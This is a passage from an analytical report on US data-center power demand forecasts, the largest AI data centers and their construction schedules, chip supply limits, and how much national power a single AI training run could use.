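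### Does efficiency lead to more use?

When more efficient machines lead people to use them more, economists call the increase a rebound. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, people use the machines so much more that total energy use rises. Koomey and colleagues object to treating the paradox as a law, because energy is only one cost of computing and a new technology also replaces older equipment that used power. How much use rises depends on whether the extra computing is worth its full cost.

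Costs in the AI industry support the argument that lower energy costs alone would not increase computing enough to cancel the energy saved. Power generation is about 7% of the cost of a data center, so halving it would cut the total by only 3.5%, too little to double demand. But new chips that use less energy also make each computation cheaper to buy, a much larger saving. For a power forecast, it makes little difference which saving causes the extra use.

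A shortage of electricity can produce the same result without any change in price. A company with a 1 GW connection and more demand than it can serve will fill that connection with whatever chips it can get. If the chips become twice as efficient, it gets twice the computing and still draws 1 GW.

Koomey and colleagues accept that AI developers have so far put all their efficiency gains into better performance. When DeepSeek's cheap models appeared in January 2025, Koomey and colleagues took them as a sign that future demand could be lower than expected, while CSIS thought they would lead to even more construction. The power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet roughly tripled during 2025. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) describe better chip design as holding demand down while a race to maximize total computing pushes it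 up. They modeled data-center demand growing 30% faster through 2030 than in their outlook of the year before.

### One data center, several requests

Forecasts can also be too high because they count projects that are not real. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) makes the fullest case for this. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the report.

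A developer can usually build a data center in two or three years, but power plants and lines often take longer. Developers therefore ask several utilities at once to find the one that can supply them soonest. Asking costs little, and the developer decides whether to sign a contract only after the utility has worked out what new equipment the site would need and when it could deliver power. Under some contracts, the customer must pay for at least 50% to 85% of the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, for terms ranging from one year to a proposed 30 years. But the utility has to start planning before anyone signs, so early requests still affect its forecast.

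Duplicate requests are hard to remove because each utility sees only its own list. Public-interest groups told federal regulators that the grid operator PJM cannot check whether a project in one utility's territory has also applied in another's. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times more requests than data centers under construction. The president of a shale gas company expected only 10% of announced projects to go ahead.

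Utilities also have little reason to be skeptical. Regulators generally let them earn a return on what they invest, so a higher forecast can justify more construction and thus more profit. If the data centers never arrive, other customers pay most of the cost. Microsoft, which could benefit from extra capacity, urged Georgia's regulators to plan mainly around mature projects with firm commitments.

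This is good evidence that raw requests predict demand poorly. It doesn't show how wrong the forecasts are, since many utilities discount early requests, as EPRI does with announced projects. The discounts are partly guesswork, because few utilities have seen enough of these projects fail to know how often they do.

London Economics International also points to Microsoft's decision in early 2025 to pause $1 billion of data centers in Ohio and part of a site in Wisconsin, but the industry as a whole kept expanding. S&P Global (2026) expected data centers' demand for grid power in 2026 to rise by about 35% in Georgia, to 4.1 GW, and by more than 50% in Ohio.

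### From 24 to 166 gigawatts

The 166 GW forecast that Bean cites comes from Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds up the forecasts utilities and grid operators file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The latest edition of its report is *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, November 2025).

| Year of forecast | Expected growth in US summer peak over five years |
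|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

The last jump looks larger in this series than it did at the time. The 2024 edition's headline figure was 128 GW, according to RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*. That was higher than the 2024 figure in this series, presumably because it included updates that utilities had announced after filing. Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* reports that John Wilson, the lead author, remembers thinking that even the 38 GW of 2023 was "huge".

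Wilson and his coauthors estimate that about 65 GW of the 90 GW that utilities expect from data centers is realistic, which would make the utilities' figure roughly 40% too high. They compared that figure with a 65 GW projection that the investment bank TD Cowen based on chip shipments, and with about 60 GW of projects that the research firm Cleanview had found scheduled to open before 2029. Both comparison figures may be too low, because TD Cowen's projection dates from mid-2024 and Cleanview's list excludes projects opening in 2029 or later and may miss others. If 65 GW is right, utilities have already removed most of the duplicate requests from their forecasts, since requests outnumber construction five or ten times and the forecasts would be only about 40% too high.

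In the reference case of Berkeley Lab's 2026 forecast, data centers' average draw rises from about 27 GW in 2025 to 74 GW in 2030. Large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory have an average draw equal to 82% of their peak. At that ratio, the 47 GW increase implies about 58 GW of new peak demand. The same conversion gives 85 GW for the lab's stress test, which combines all of its high assumptions. That is still slightly below the utilities' 90 GW.

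The utilities' energy forecasts are harder to defend than their peak forecasts. They imply that electricity use will grow 5.7% a year to 2030, while EIA expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. For electricity use to grow 5.7% a year with the forecast peaks, new demand would need a load factor of 96%. Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies suspect that some utilities assume large customers run at full power all year, an assumption Wilson and colleagues call unrealistic.

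Koomey and colleagues found that forecasts by 14 utilities and grid operators, covering about three-quarters of US generation, typically exceeded actual generation between 2009 and 2023. They presented the steep 2023 forecast, of about 2.4% annual growth to 2033, as a departure from that history. National sales then grew 2.3% a year from 2023 to 2025. That forecast has been about right so far, although two years is a short test and the starting year had mild weather.

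Koomey and colleagues used the top of EPRI's May 2024 range, 404 TWh in 2030, to show that data centers would be only one of several sources of growth, even in what they called an extremely high case. But that EPRI forecast may have been too low, since the bottom of its 2026 range is 380 TWh.

### Capping demand by the world's chip supply

Even if every planned data center is real, someone has to make the chips. London Economics International used this to test the utilities' forecasts in July 2025:

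1. It added up the forecasts for areas with 77% of US electricity use, choosing the low case where there was a range. Data-center demand rose by 57 GW between 2024 and 2030.
2. It estimated that each new AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, would need about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030.
3. It estimated chip supply by starting from 3.85 million in 2023 and applying growth that averaged 10.7% a year, which gave 7.9 million in 2030.
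4. The chips made from 2025 through 2030 would draw 63 GW worldwide.

The US forecasts would be right only if the country received 90% of the world's new AI chips. It had less than half of the world's data-center capacity, and half of the new chips would support only about 31 GW of growth.

The method is reasonable, but the supply figures were too low almost from the start. The growth rates came from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. AI chips are a small part of that industry, and their makers can outbid phone and PC companies for factory space. CSIS estimated that even its fastest scenario, with 84 GW of AI power demand in 2030, would take only 15% to 50% of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

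AI chip sales have since exceeded London Economics International's estimate. The firm's figures imply that the AI chips made from 2023 through 2025 would need about 20 GW. Epoch AI estimates that all major AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025 need about 30 GW. Berkeley Lab's data show just over 7 million AI chips shipping in 2024, close to the level London Economics International expected for 2030, though the data include custom chips that the firm left out.

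The table compares these estimates of how much US demand will grow by 2030. The Berkeley Lab figures use the 82% load factor from Virginia.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| London Economics International | Half of the world's new AI chips, from 2024 | 31 GW |
| London Economics International | Utilities' forecasts for 77% of the country, from 2024 | 57 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centers, reference case, from 2025 | 58 GW (40–85) |
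| Wilson and colleagues | Data centers, after correction, from 2025 | 65 GW |
| CSIS | Generative AI, fastest scenario, from 2024 | 80 GW |
| Wilson and colleagues | Data centers in utilities' forecasts, from 2025 | 90 GW |

Chip supply could still limit demand. Berkeley Lab assumes in its forecast that manufacturers can deliver the chips that market researchers expect, but the shortage of high-bandwidth memory may prevent that for the next year or two. Current evidence suggests, though, that the limit is closer to 60 GW than 30 GW.

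### If AI revenue cannot pay for the build

The financial objection has become stronger. In early 2025, CSIS estimated that in its fastest scenario, the US generative AI industry's annual interest and depreciation (the value its equipment loses with age) would rise from $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030. CSIS considered this manageable because US businesses already had $5.2 trillion a year in such costs.

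CSIS gave two examples of how AI could earn back the money invested in it. AI could raise the productivity of US software engineers by 42%, or about a fifth of people in the developed world could each pay $160 a month for it. Neither would bring in enough to cover electricity and staff as well, or to make a profit.

Spending has since grown well beyond the level CSIS considered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year worldwide. If spending stayed at that level and owners wrote off their equipment over the five years CSIS assumes, depreciation alone would eventually reach about $1 trillion a year. That is roughly what CSIS expects all US software engineers together to earn in 2030. Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue and OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 add up to about $82 billion. But most AI computing probably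 goes to other uses, and technology companies rarely say how much AI adds to their advertising or cloud income.

A shortfall would probably reduce new construction much more than the use of existing data centers. Stargate's price is $50 billion per gigawatt, or $10 billion a year when depreciated over five years. Electricity for that gigawatt costs about $440 million a year at a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. An owner who could never recover the purchase price would still make money by running the chips, and so would anyone who bought them out of bankruptcy. The dot-com crash partly followed this pattern. Internet stocks collapsed from 2000, but US data centers used nearly 90% more electricity in 2005 than in 2000.

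## How large AI data centers are now, and which planned ones are on schedule

The largest known AI data center has about 1.2 GW of IT power, and the largest one under construction should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. Construction is the most direct test so far of how fast clusters are growing, because buildings and cooling fans can be seen in satellite images, while forecasts of chip supply and revenue are hard to check before the year they cover.

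### The five largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. At the end of November 2026 these five had the most IT power:

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,740 | 1.48 million |
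| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,240 | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,180 | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 810 | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 | 760 | 0.77 million |

The facility power figures are approximate. Except at Abilene, they are IT power multiplied by the defaults in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which are 1.2 for very large cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The Abilene figure uses a specific estimate of 147 MW for each of the eight buildings.

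AI data centers' average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity. At that rate, Colossus 2 would average 1.0 to 1.4 GW, or 0.2% to 0.3% of US generation in 2025. All 99 sites together have 20.4 GW of facility power and would average 12 to 16 GW.

The figures for Abilene and Prometheus include capacity that Epoch AI assumes came online after the latest available evidence. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes they started operating around November 1, based on how long the earlier buildings took. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gives 471 MW for that site at the end of August, and reaches 676 MW by assuming that two gas plants were fully running by November 30. If both assumptions are wrong, Fairwater Atlanta is the third-largest site instead of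 the fifth.

Colossus 2 took first place only recently. It had 946 MW and ranked behind New Carlisle in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6. Its owner is still adding chips quickly. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that the additions would bring the company close to 1.44 million GPUs in operation.

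### Estimating power from satellite images

Companies rarely publish how much power a site can use on a given date, so Epoch AI estimates it. It finds sites through news reports and permits, then buys satellite images to see when crews clear the land, finish the roofs, and install cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is complete.

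Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. The estimate uses this formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Each cooling unit's capacity is estimated from its type, size and fans, based on specifications for hundreds of commercial products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the same building listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW.

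Estimating a data center's power is simpler and more reliable when its chips are known. SpaceX reported in its stock market filing that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 MW. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means roughly 890 to 1,740 MW, so its lead over New Carlisle is uncertain. An estimate can also be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the cooling equipment. An early estimate for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin came to 1.5 GW because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. New Carlisle has no large outdoor cooling units to count, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on permits, roof dates and chip counts.

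Even with these errors, the estimates are more useful than some owners' announcements. In a post on January 17, 2026, Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April (quoted in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the cluster's IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June.

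### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The fitted growth rate is 2.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. A Google site in Nebraska held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, reached 278 MW in February 2025. New Carlisle then raised the record three times, to 398, 626 and 910 MW, before Colossus 2 passed it in June 2026.

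Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The record for power capacity has grown 2.3 times a year, so computing per watt at the record-holding sites has risen about 43% a year. That is close to the 40% improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI measures separately. The check is only rough because different sites often hold the two records. Abilene has 20% less IT power than New Carlisle but 25% more computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips do more work per watt than New Carlisle's Amazon Trainium2 chips.

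Aschenbrenner's table put the largest cluster in 2026 at 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 has 1.48 million H100-equivalents and cost about $47 billion, based on Epoch AI's assumption of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. His forecast for 2026 was good if a whole site counts as one cluster. However, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with two other companies, and Epoch AI cautions that a data center does not necessarily work as one training cluster even if all its servers are connected.

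Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" forecast that the largest training cluster in 2028 would have 10 million H100-equivalents and use 10 GW. The largest site due that year, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 4.5 million H100-equivalents and about 2.7 GW of facility power.

### Extending the power record to 2030

Colossus 2 had a record 946 MW of IT power in mid-June 2026. If the record doubled every ten months, it would grow 19-fold in the 42.5 months to the start of 2030, reaching 18 GW. It would reach 41 GW by the end of 2030.

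Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference over that period. The facility figures below add 30% for cooling and losses.

| Growth in the record per year | IT power at the start of 2030 | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (slope through the sites planned to 2028) | 4 GW | 5 GW |
| 1.9 times (low end of the measured trend) | 9 GW | 12 GW |
| 2.3 times (measured trend) | 18 GW | 23 GW |
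| 2.7 times (high end) | 32 GW | 42 GW |

The 1.5 row seems the most realistic to me on current plans; the others need sites that nobody has started building.

 

The trend is based on six records over two years, and extending it to 2030 means projecting over a period nearly twice as long as the data cover. Epoch AI identified three sites that would set records in 2028, but each would have about half the power the trend predicts. Epoch considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because the projected dates and sizes are uncertain. At the end of November, Colossus 2 was also slightly below the roughly 1.4 GW the trend predicted.

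We have almost no data to check the trend against after 2028, because the database only includes sites where construction has started, which limits it to the next two or three years. A site that opens in 2030 could still be missing from it. But at $38 billion per gigawatt, 18 GW of IT power would cost about $680 billion, or 80% of what OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing through 2030.

### How late the first gigawatt sites were

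Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The results below use the same facility-to-IT power ratios as the first table.

| Site | Forecast | Estimated result | Time from land clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15 months |
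| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 GW in November | |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW in November | |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 months |

Three sites passed 1 GW two to four months late, and two have not reached it. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five of Meta's ordinary data centers and a tent from its count for the site in April, after an industry expert said that those buildings were not for AI.

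A delay of a few months matters little for a forecast of 2030. With building times of 15 to 29 months, a company could start a 1 GW site in 2027 and finish it before the end of the decade. Much larger sites are harder to judge because nobody has completed one.

The first part of Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin data center went live ahead of schedule, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*. Microsoft does not expect to complete the second facility there until 2028.

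### Stargate's seven sites

OpenAI's Stargate project had seven US sites under development in April 2026, with over 9 GW of facility power planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI initially estimated the Abilene site's operating capacity at 0.6 GW in that report. Five days later, it cut the estimate to about 0.3 GW of facility power after Oracle posted that only 0.2 GW was running there.

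| Site | Planned facility power | Planned completion | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2026 | Six buildings delivered by September, the last two probably running since November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | End of 2028 | Nothing online in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | End of 2028 | State blocked a gas pipeline |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 | First building due in October 2026 |
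| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | End of 2028 | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | End of 2028 | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

Abilene is now close to its full planned size, so about an eighth of the total planned capacity is operating. Five other sites have to deliver about 8 GW by the end of 2028. They can be built in parallel, but Abilene took 29 months to reach 1.2 GW and was late. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene's third and fourth buildings were due to be finished in March 2026, according to building permits, but were still not online in June.

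The New Mexico site looks the most likely to fall behind schedule. It was going to run on its own 2.45 GW gas plant, but the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied the fuel, so Cleanview expects the site to miss its 2027 opening.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so there was still demand for the power after OpenAI canceled its expansion.

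### Hyperion and the other large expansions

Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, has been delayed the most. ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* reported in 2025 that the first 1.5 GW would come online in 2026. By November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, 2026, projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later.

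The new dates are when the utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects to finish the gas plants that will supply the site. The buildings are not causing the delay, since three were complete in September 2026 and crews were installing cooling equipment in most of the others. Finished halls may therefore stand idle for a year or more unless Meta finds temporary power.

| Site | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Current estimate of completion |
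|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,531 | February 2027 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 (July) | 2,263 | Spring 2028 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 1,022 | July 2028 |
| Hyperion | 0 | 2,064 | End of 2029 |

Epoch AI now projects a smaller and later Fairwater Wisconsin than it did before. *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of power by late 2027, but called this figure more speculative than its other estimates. The newer projection in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* works out to about 2.7 GW of facility power, roughly half a year later.

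None of these sites would provide the 5 GW that Anthropic expected to need for one training run in 2028. Colossus 2 could have about 2.1 GW of facility power in early 2027. That would be enough for the 2 GW run Anthropic expected that year, but only if one of the site's three users had the whole site to itself.

### The 10 GW campus in Ohio

The 10 GW campus that OpenAI has leased at Portsmouth, Ohio, would be several times larger than anything in the table. It would have 8 GW of IT power. If cooling and losses add 20%, the campus would draw up to 9.6 GW, slightly more than the 9.2 GW of gas plants in the plan could supply.

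If the first 800 MW started in mid-2028 and capacity then grew steadily until the end of 2032, the campus would have about 3 GW of IT power at the start of 2030 and 5 GW at the end. It could then be the largest AI data center in the country, but it would still be about half the size of a 10 GW cluster.

SpaceX wants to build a data center campus, which Musk named Colossus 3 on November 27, in Cochise County, Arizona. The company has requested 6 GW of power for it, but the project is still at an early stage. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote planned for December 9.

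### Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027

Most data centers are much smaller than these sites, and national forecasts depend on how many open on time. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026) forecasts that US data-center demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. The bank expects total capacity of about 95 GW at the end of 2027 and assumes that data centers use 70% of it.

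Historically, about 72% of the data centers due within four quarters opened on time. The analysts now expect a lower rate, with about 60% of the capacity due within one year and 50% of the capacity due within two years opening on schedule. Shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay.

The 66 GW forecast appears to include this discount already, so halving it again would count the discount twice. After applying the discount, the analysts expected 11.5 GW of new capacity in the last three quarters of 2026. Adding the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter gives 13.7 GW, close to the 13.6 GW in their forecast for the year.

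The forecast will be right only if construction speeds up sharply. Developers added 6.4 GW in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, and they are forecast to add 36.3 GW in 2027. If they kept adding 2.2 GW a quarter, demand at the end of 2027 would be about 44 GW instead of the forecast 66 GW.

The 66 GW is also an end-of-year figure. If capacity grew evenly during 2027, average draw would be about 54 GW, or 470 TWh over the year. Berkeley Lab's reference case gives about 42 GW for 2027. With the same assumption of even growth, Goldman Sachs's figures imply that data centers' average draw will grow by about 17 GW between 2026 and 2027, twice the growth EIA expects in the whole country's electricity use. Either EIA's forecast is far too low or many of these data centers will open later than Goldman Sachs expects.

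A typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, but the analysts think heavy spending could shorten that to a year. They also think some regions may have to turn data centers away, particularly in the Mid-Atlantic, the Northwest and the middle of the country, where developers plan far more data centers than new power plants.

### Where local opposition has stopped projects

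AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

Opponents have had the most success before construction starts. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, shelved an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Lordstown banned future data centers but left the small Stargate site there in place. The pause Governor Abbott announced in Texas in August could matter more, because Texas has more large AI sites than any other state. The three Texas Stargate sites had already broken ground by then.

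Opponents have found it much harder to stop a large site once it is running. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes fights in the Memphis area over permits and pollution from dozens of temporary gas turbines. Colossus 2 still grew from 239 MW to over 1,200 MW in about a year.

In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed eight contested, blocked or canceled projects, compared with 96 large AI sites operating or under construction. The list is probably far from complete, since a developer who meets resistance early can withdraw before the project attracts national attention. Opposition will probably have little effect on sites opening before 2029, because most of them are already under construction. A 5 or 10 GW campus planned for 2030 still needs land, permits and power lines, and a county or state could block any of these.

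## How much national data-center power one training run could use

In the highest case that Smith and colleagues modeled for Berkeley Lab, all US data centers together use 843 TWh in 2030. A single 100 GW cluster running all year would use slightly more, 876 TWh. A 10 GW cluster would use about 88 TWh, a little over an eighth of the total in the lab's reference case.

The table gives the cluster and national forecasts in the same units. The cluster rows are upper limits, calculated as if each cluster ran at full power all year. The national rows are averages.

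| Load | Average draw (GW) | Energy in a year (TWh) | Compared with the 2030 reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 in November 2026 | 1.7 | 15 | 2% |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, one run in 2030, low end | 4 | 35 | 5% |
| Anthropic, one run in 2028 | 5 | 44 | 7% |
| RAND, one location in 2030 | 8 | 70 | 11% |
| All US AI training in 2030, reference case | 9 | 81 | 12% |
| Aschenbrenner, one cluster in 2028 | 10 | 88 | 13% |
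| Epoch AI and EPRI, one run in 2030, high end | 16 | 140 | 22% |
| EPRI, all US data centers in 2030, low | 43 | 380 | 59% |
| All US AI in 2030, reference case | 46 | 405 | 62% |
| IEA, all US data centers in 2030 | 49 | 425 | 65% |
| Smith and colleagues, all US data centers in 2030, reference case | 74 | 649 | 100% |
| EPRI, all US data centers in 2030, high | 90 | 790 | 122% |
| Smith and colleagues, all US data centers in 2030, high | 96 | 843 | 130% |
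| Aschenbrenner, one cluster in 2030 | 100 | 876 | 135% |

Real clusters average less than full capacity, but even at 80%, the 100 GW cluster would use 701 TWh a year, more than the total in the reference case.

The row for all US AI training comes from the lab's assumption that training will use about 20% of AI servers' power in 2030. On that assumption, one 10 GW cluster would use more electricity than all AI training in the country. Anthropic expected US frontier training to need 20 to 25 GW as early as 2028, more than twice the lab's figure for all US training, although Anthropic's number is for capacity. The lab took the 20% from the market-research firm Omdia and uses it only to estimate how busy the servers are, so it is weak evidence against a 10 GW run.

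A single run also uses less energy than its cluster does in a year. At 10 GW, a 100-day run uses 24 TWh, and a nine-month run, which Epoch AI considers about the longest worth doing, uses 66 TWh. The owner would use the chips for other work the rest of the year, so the yearly figures are still the right ones for planning power plants.

### Epoch AI's share calculation

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started with the national supply and estimated how much of it one developer could use for one training run. All results below are for capacity, the most power that data centers could draw at once.

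1. US data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average and used about half of their capacity, so they had around 40 GW of it.
2. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030.
3. Websites, ordinary cloud services and other uses had about 37 GW. With growth of 8% a year they would need 60 GW in 2030, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
4. The company with the most AI capacity would have 33% of it, or 10 GW.
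5. That company would put 80% of its capacity into its largest run, which gives 8 GW.

Because AI gets only the power left over from other uses, the estimate depends heavily on the growth rate in the second step. Epoch AI thought growth of 10% to 30% a year was achievable. At 10%, AI would get 11 GW and the training run 3 GW. At 30%, AI would get 133 GW and the run 35 GW. After allowing for uncertainty about existing capacity as well, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW for the run.

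The last two steps had the least evidence behind them. The 33% was a best guess; for comparison, Meta reportedly bought a quarter of the H100 chips shipped to major companies in 2023. The 80% came from a rule of thumb that a developer should use about as much computing to train models as to run them. If each model takes four times as much computing to train as the last, then a developer training the next model while running the current one would presumably use four times as much computing for training as for running, or 80% of the total.

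### How much computing one company has

Figures on chip ownership make 33% look reasonable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

But owners rent out many of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and its research lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with products such as ad recommendations.

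No single lab uses close to a third of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. About 16 million were probably running worldwide, so OpenAI had around 11% and DeepMind 10%. The estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

Those are shares of the world's computing, so they must be converted to shares of the US total. The United States has about half of the world's AI capacity. If all of OpenAI's chips had been in the United States, OpenAI would have had about 22% of the US total.

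The leading labs' shares of the world's AI computing power are growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and keep growing a third faster than the rest of the world. Their combined share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, or 40% each at the end of 2030 if split equally.

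The labs' finances support this so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in an August 2026 interview that Anthropic earns enough from serving customers to put the profit into more training. Once the labs hold most of the supply, though, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that growing fourfold a year would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

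### How much of that goes into one run

The 80% assumption is far from normal practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models.

Final training runs took 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model.

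Research took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, so at 9.6% of that half, final runs would have taken about 5% of everything.

The share is higher while a run lasts. If the whole 5% went into a single 100-day run, the run would use about 18% of the company's computing during that time, or 41% with MiniMax's ratio.

Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. This idle time matters less for power capacity, because a chip takes up room in a data center even when it is idle.

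The largest training run on record drew just over 100 MW as of August 2026, according to Epoch AI's database, which Poleg cites in *Frontier training power draw*. EPRI's estimate for Grok 3 was higher, at around 150 MW, but even that is only 0.7% of the 22 GW that US data centers drew on average in 2024. A 10 GW run in 2030 would use over 13% of US data-center power in the reference case, about 20 times Grok 3's share. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the real record is probably higher by now.

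A single training run at Meta's Prometheus site could use a much larger share of national data-center power. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in many buildings working as one machine. Meta used the first phase of the site to train its Muse models, and plans to have about 1 million chips there working in sync.

Hardware failures make it difficult to use a full cluster for one training run, because a fault in one server can slow or stop the whole job. Meta's training of Muse Wonder was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours, and later fixes raised the interval to 54,000. At that rate, a run on 1 million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Meta kept more than 85% of its main training time productive, but to do the same with the full cluster, it would have to recover much faster or have far fewer faults.

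### The calculation with 2026 figures

Berkeley Lab counts AI servers directly rather than subtracting other uses from a total. It puts AI's average draw at 46 GW. If AI data centers run at an average of 70% of capacity, that draw requires 66 GW of capacity, more than twice what Epoch AI expected in 2024.

| Assumption | Epoch AI (2024) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI capacity in 2030 | 30 GW | 50 GW | 66 GW | 70 GW |
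| Share held by the largest company | 33% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
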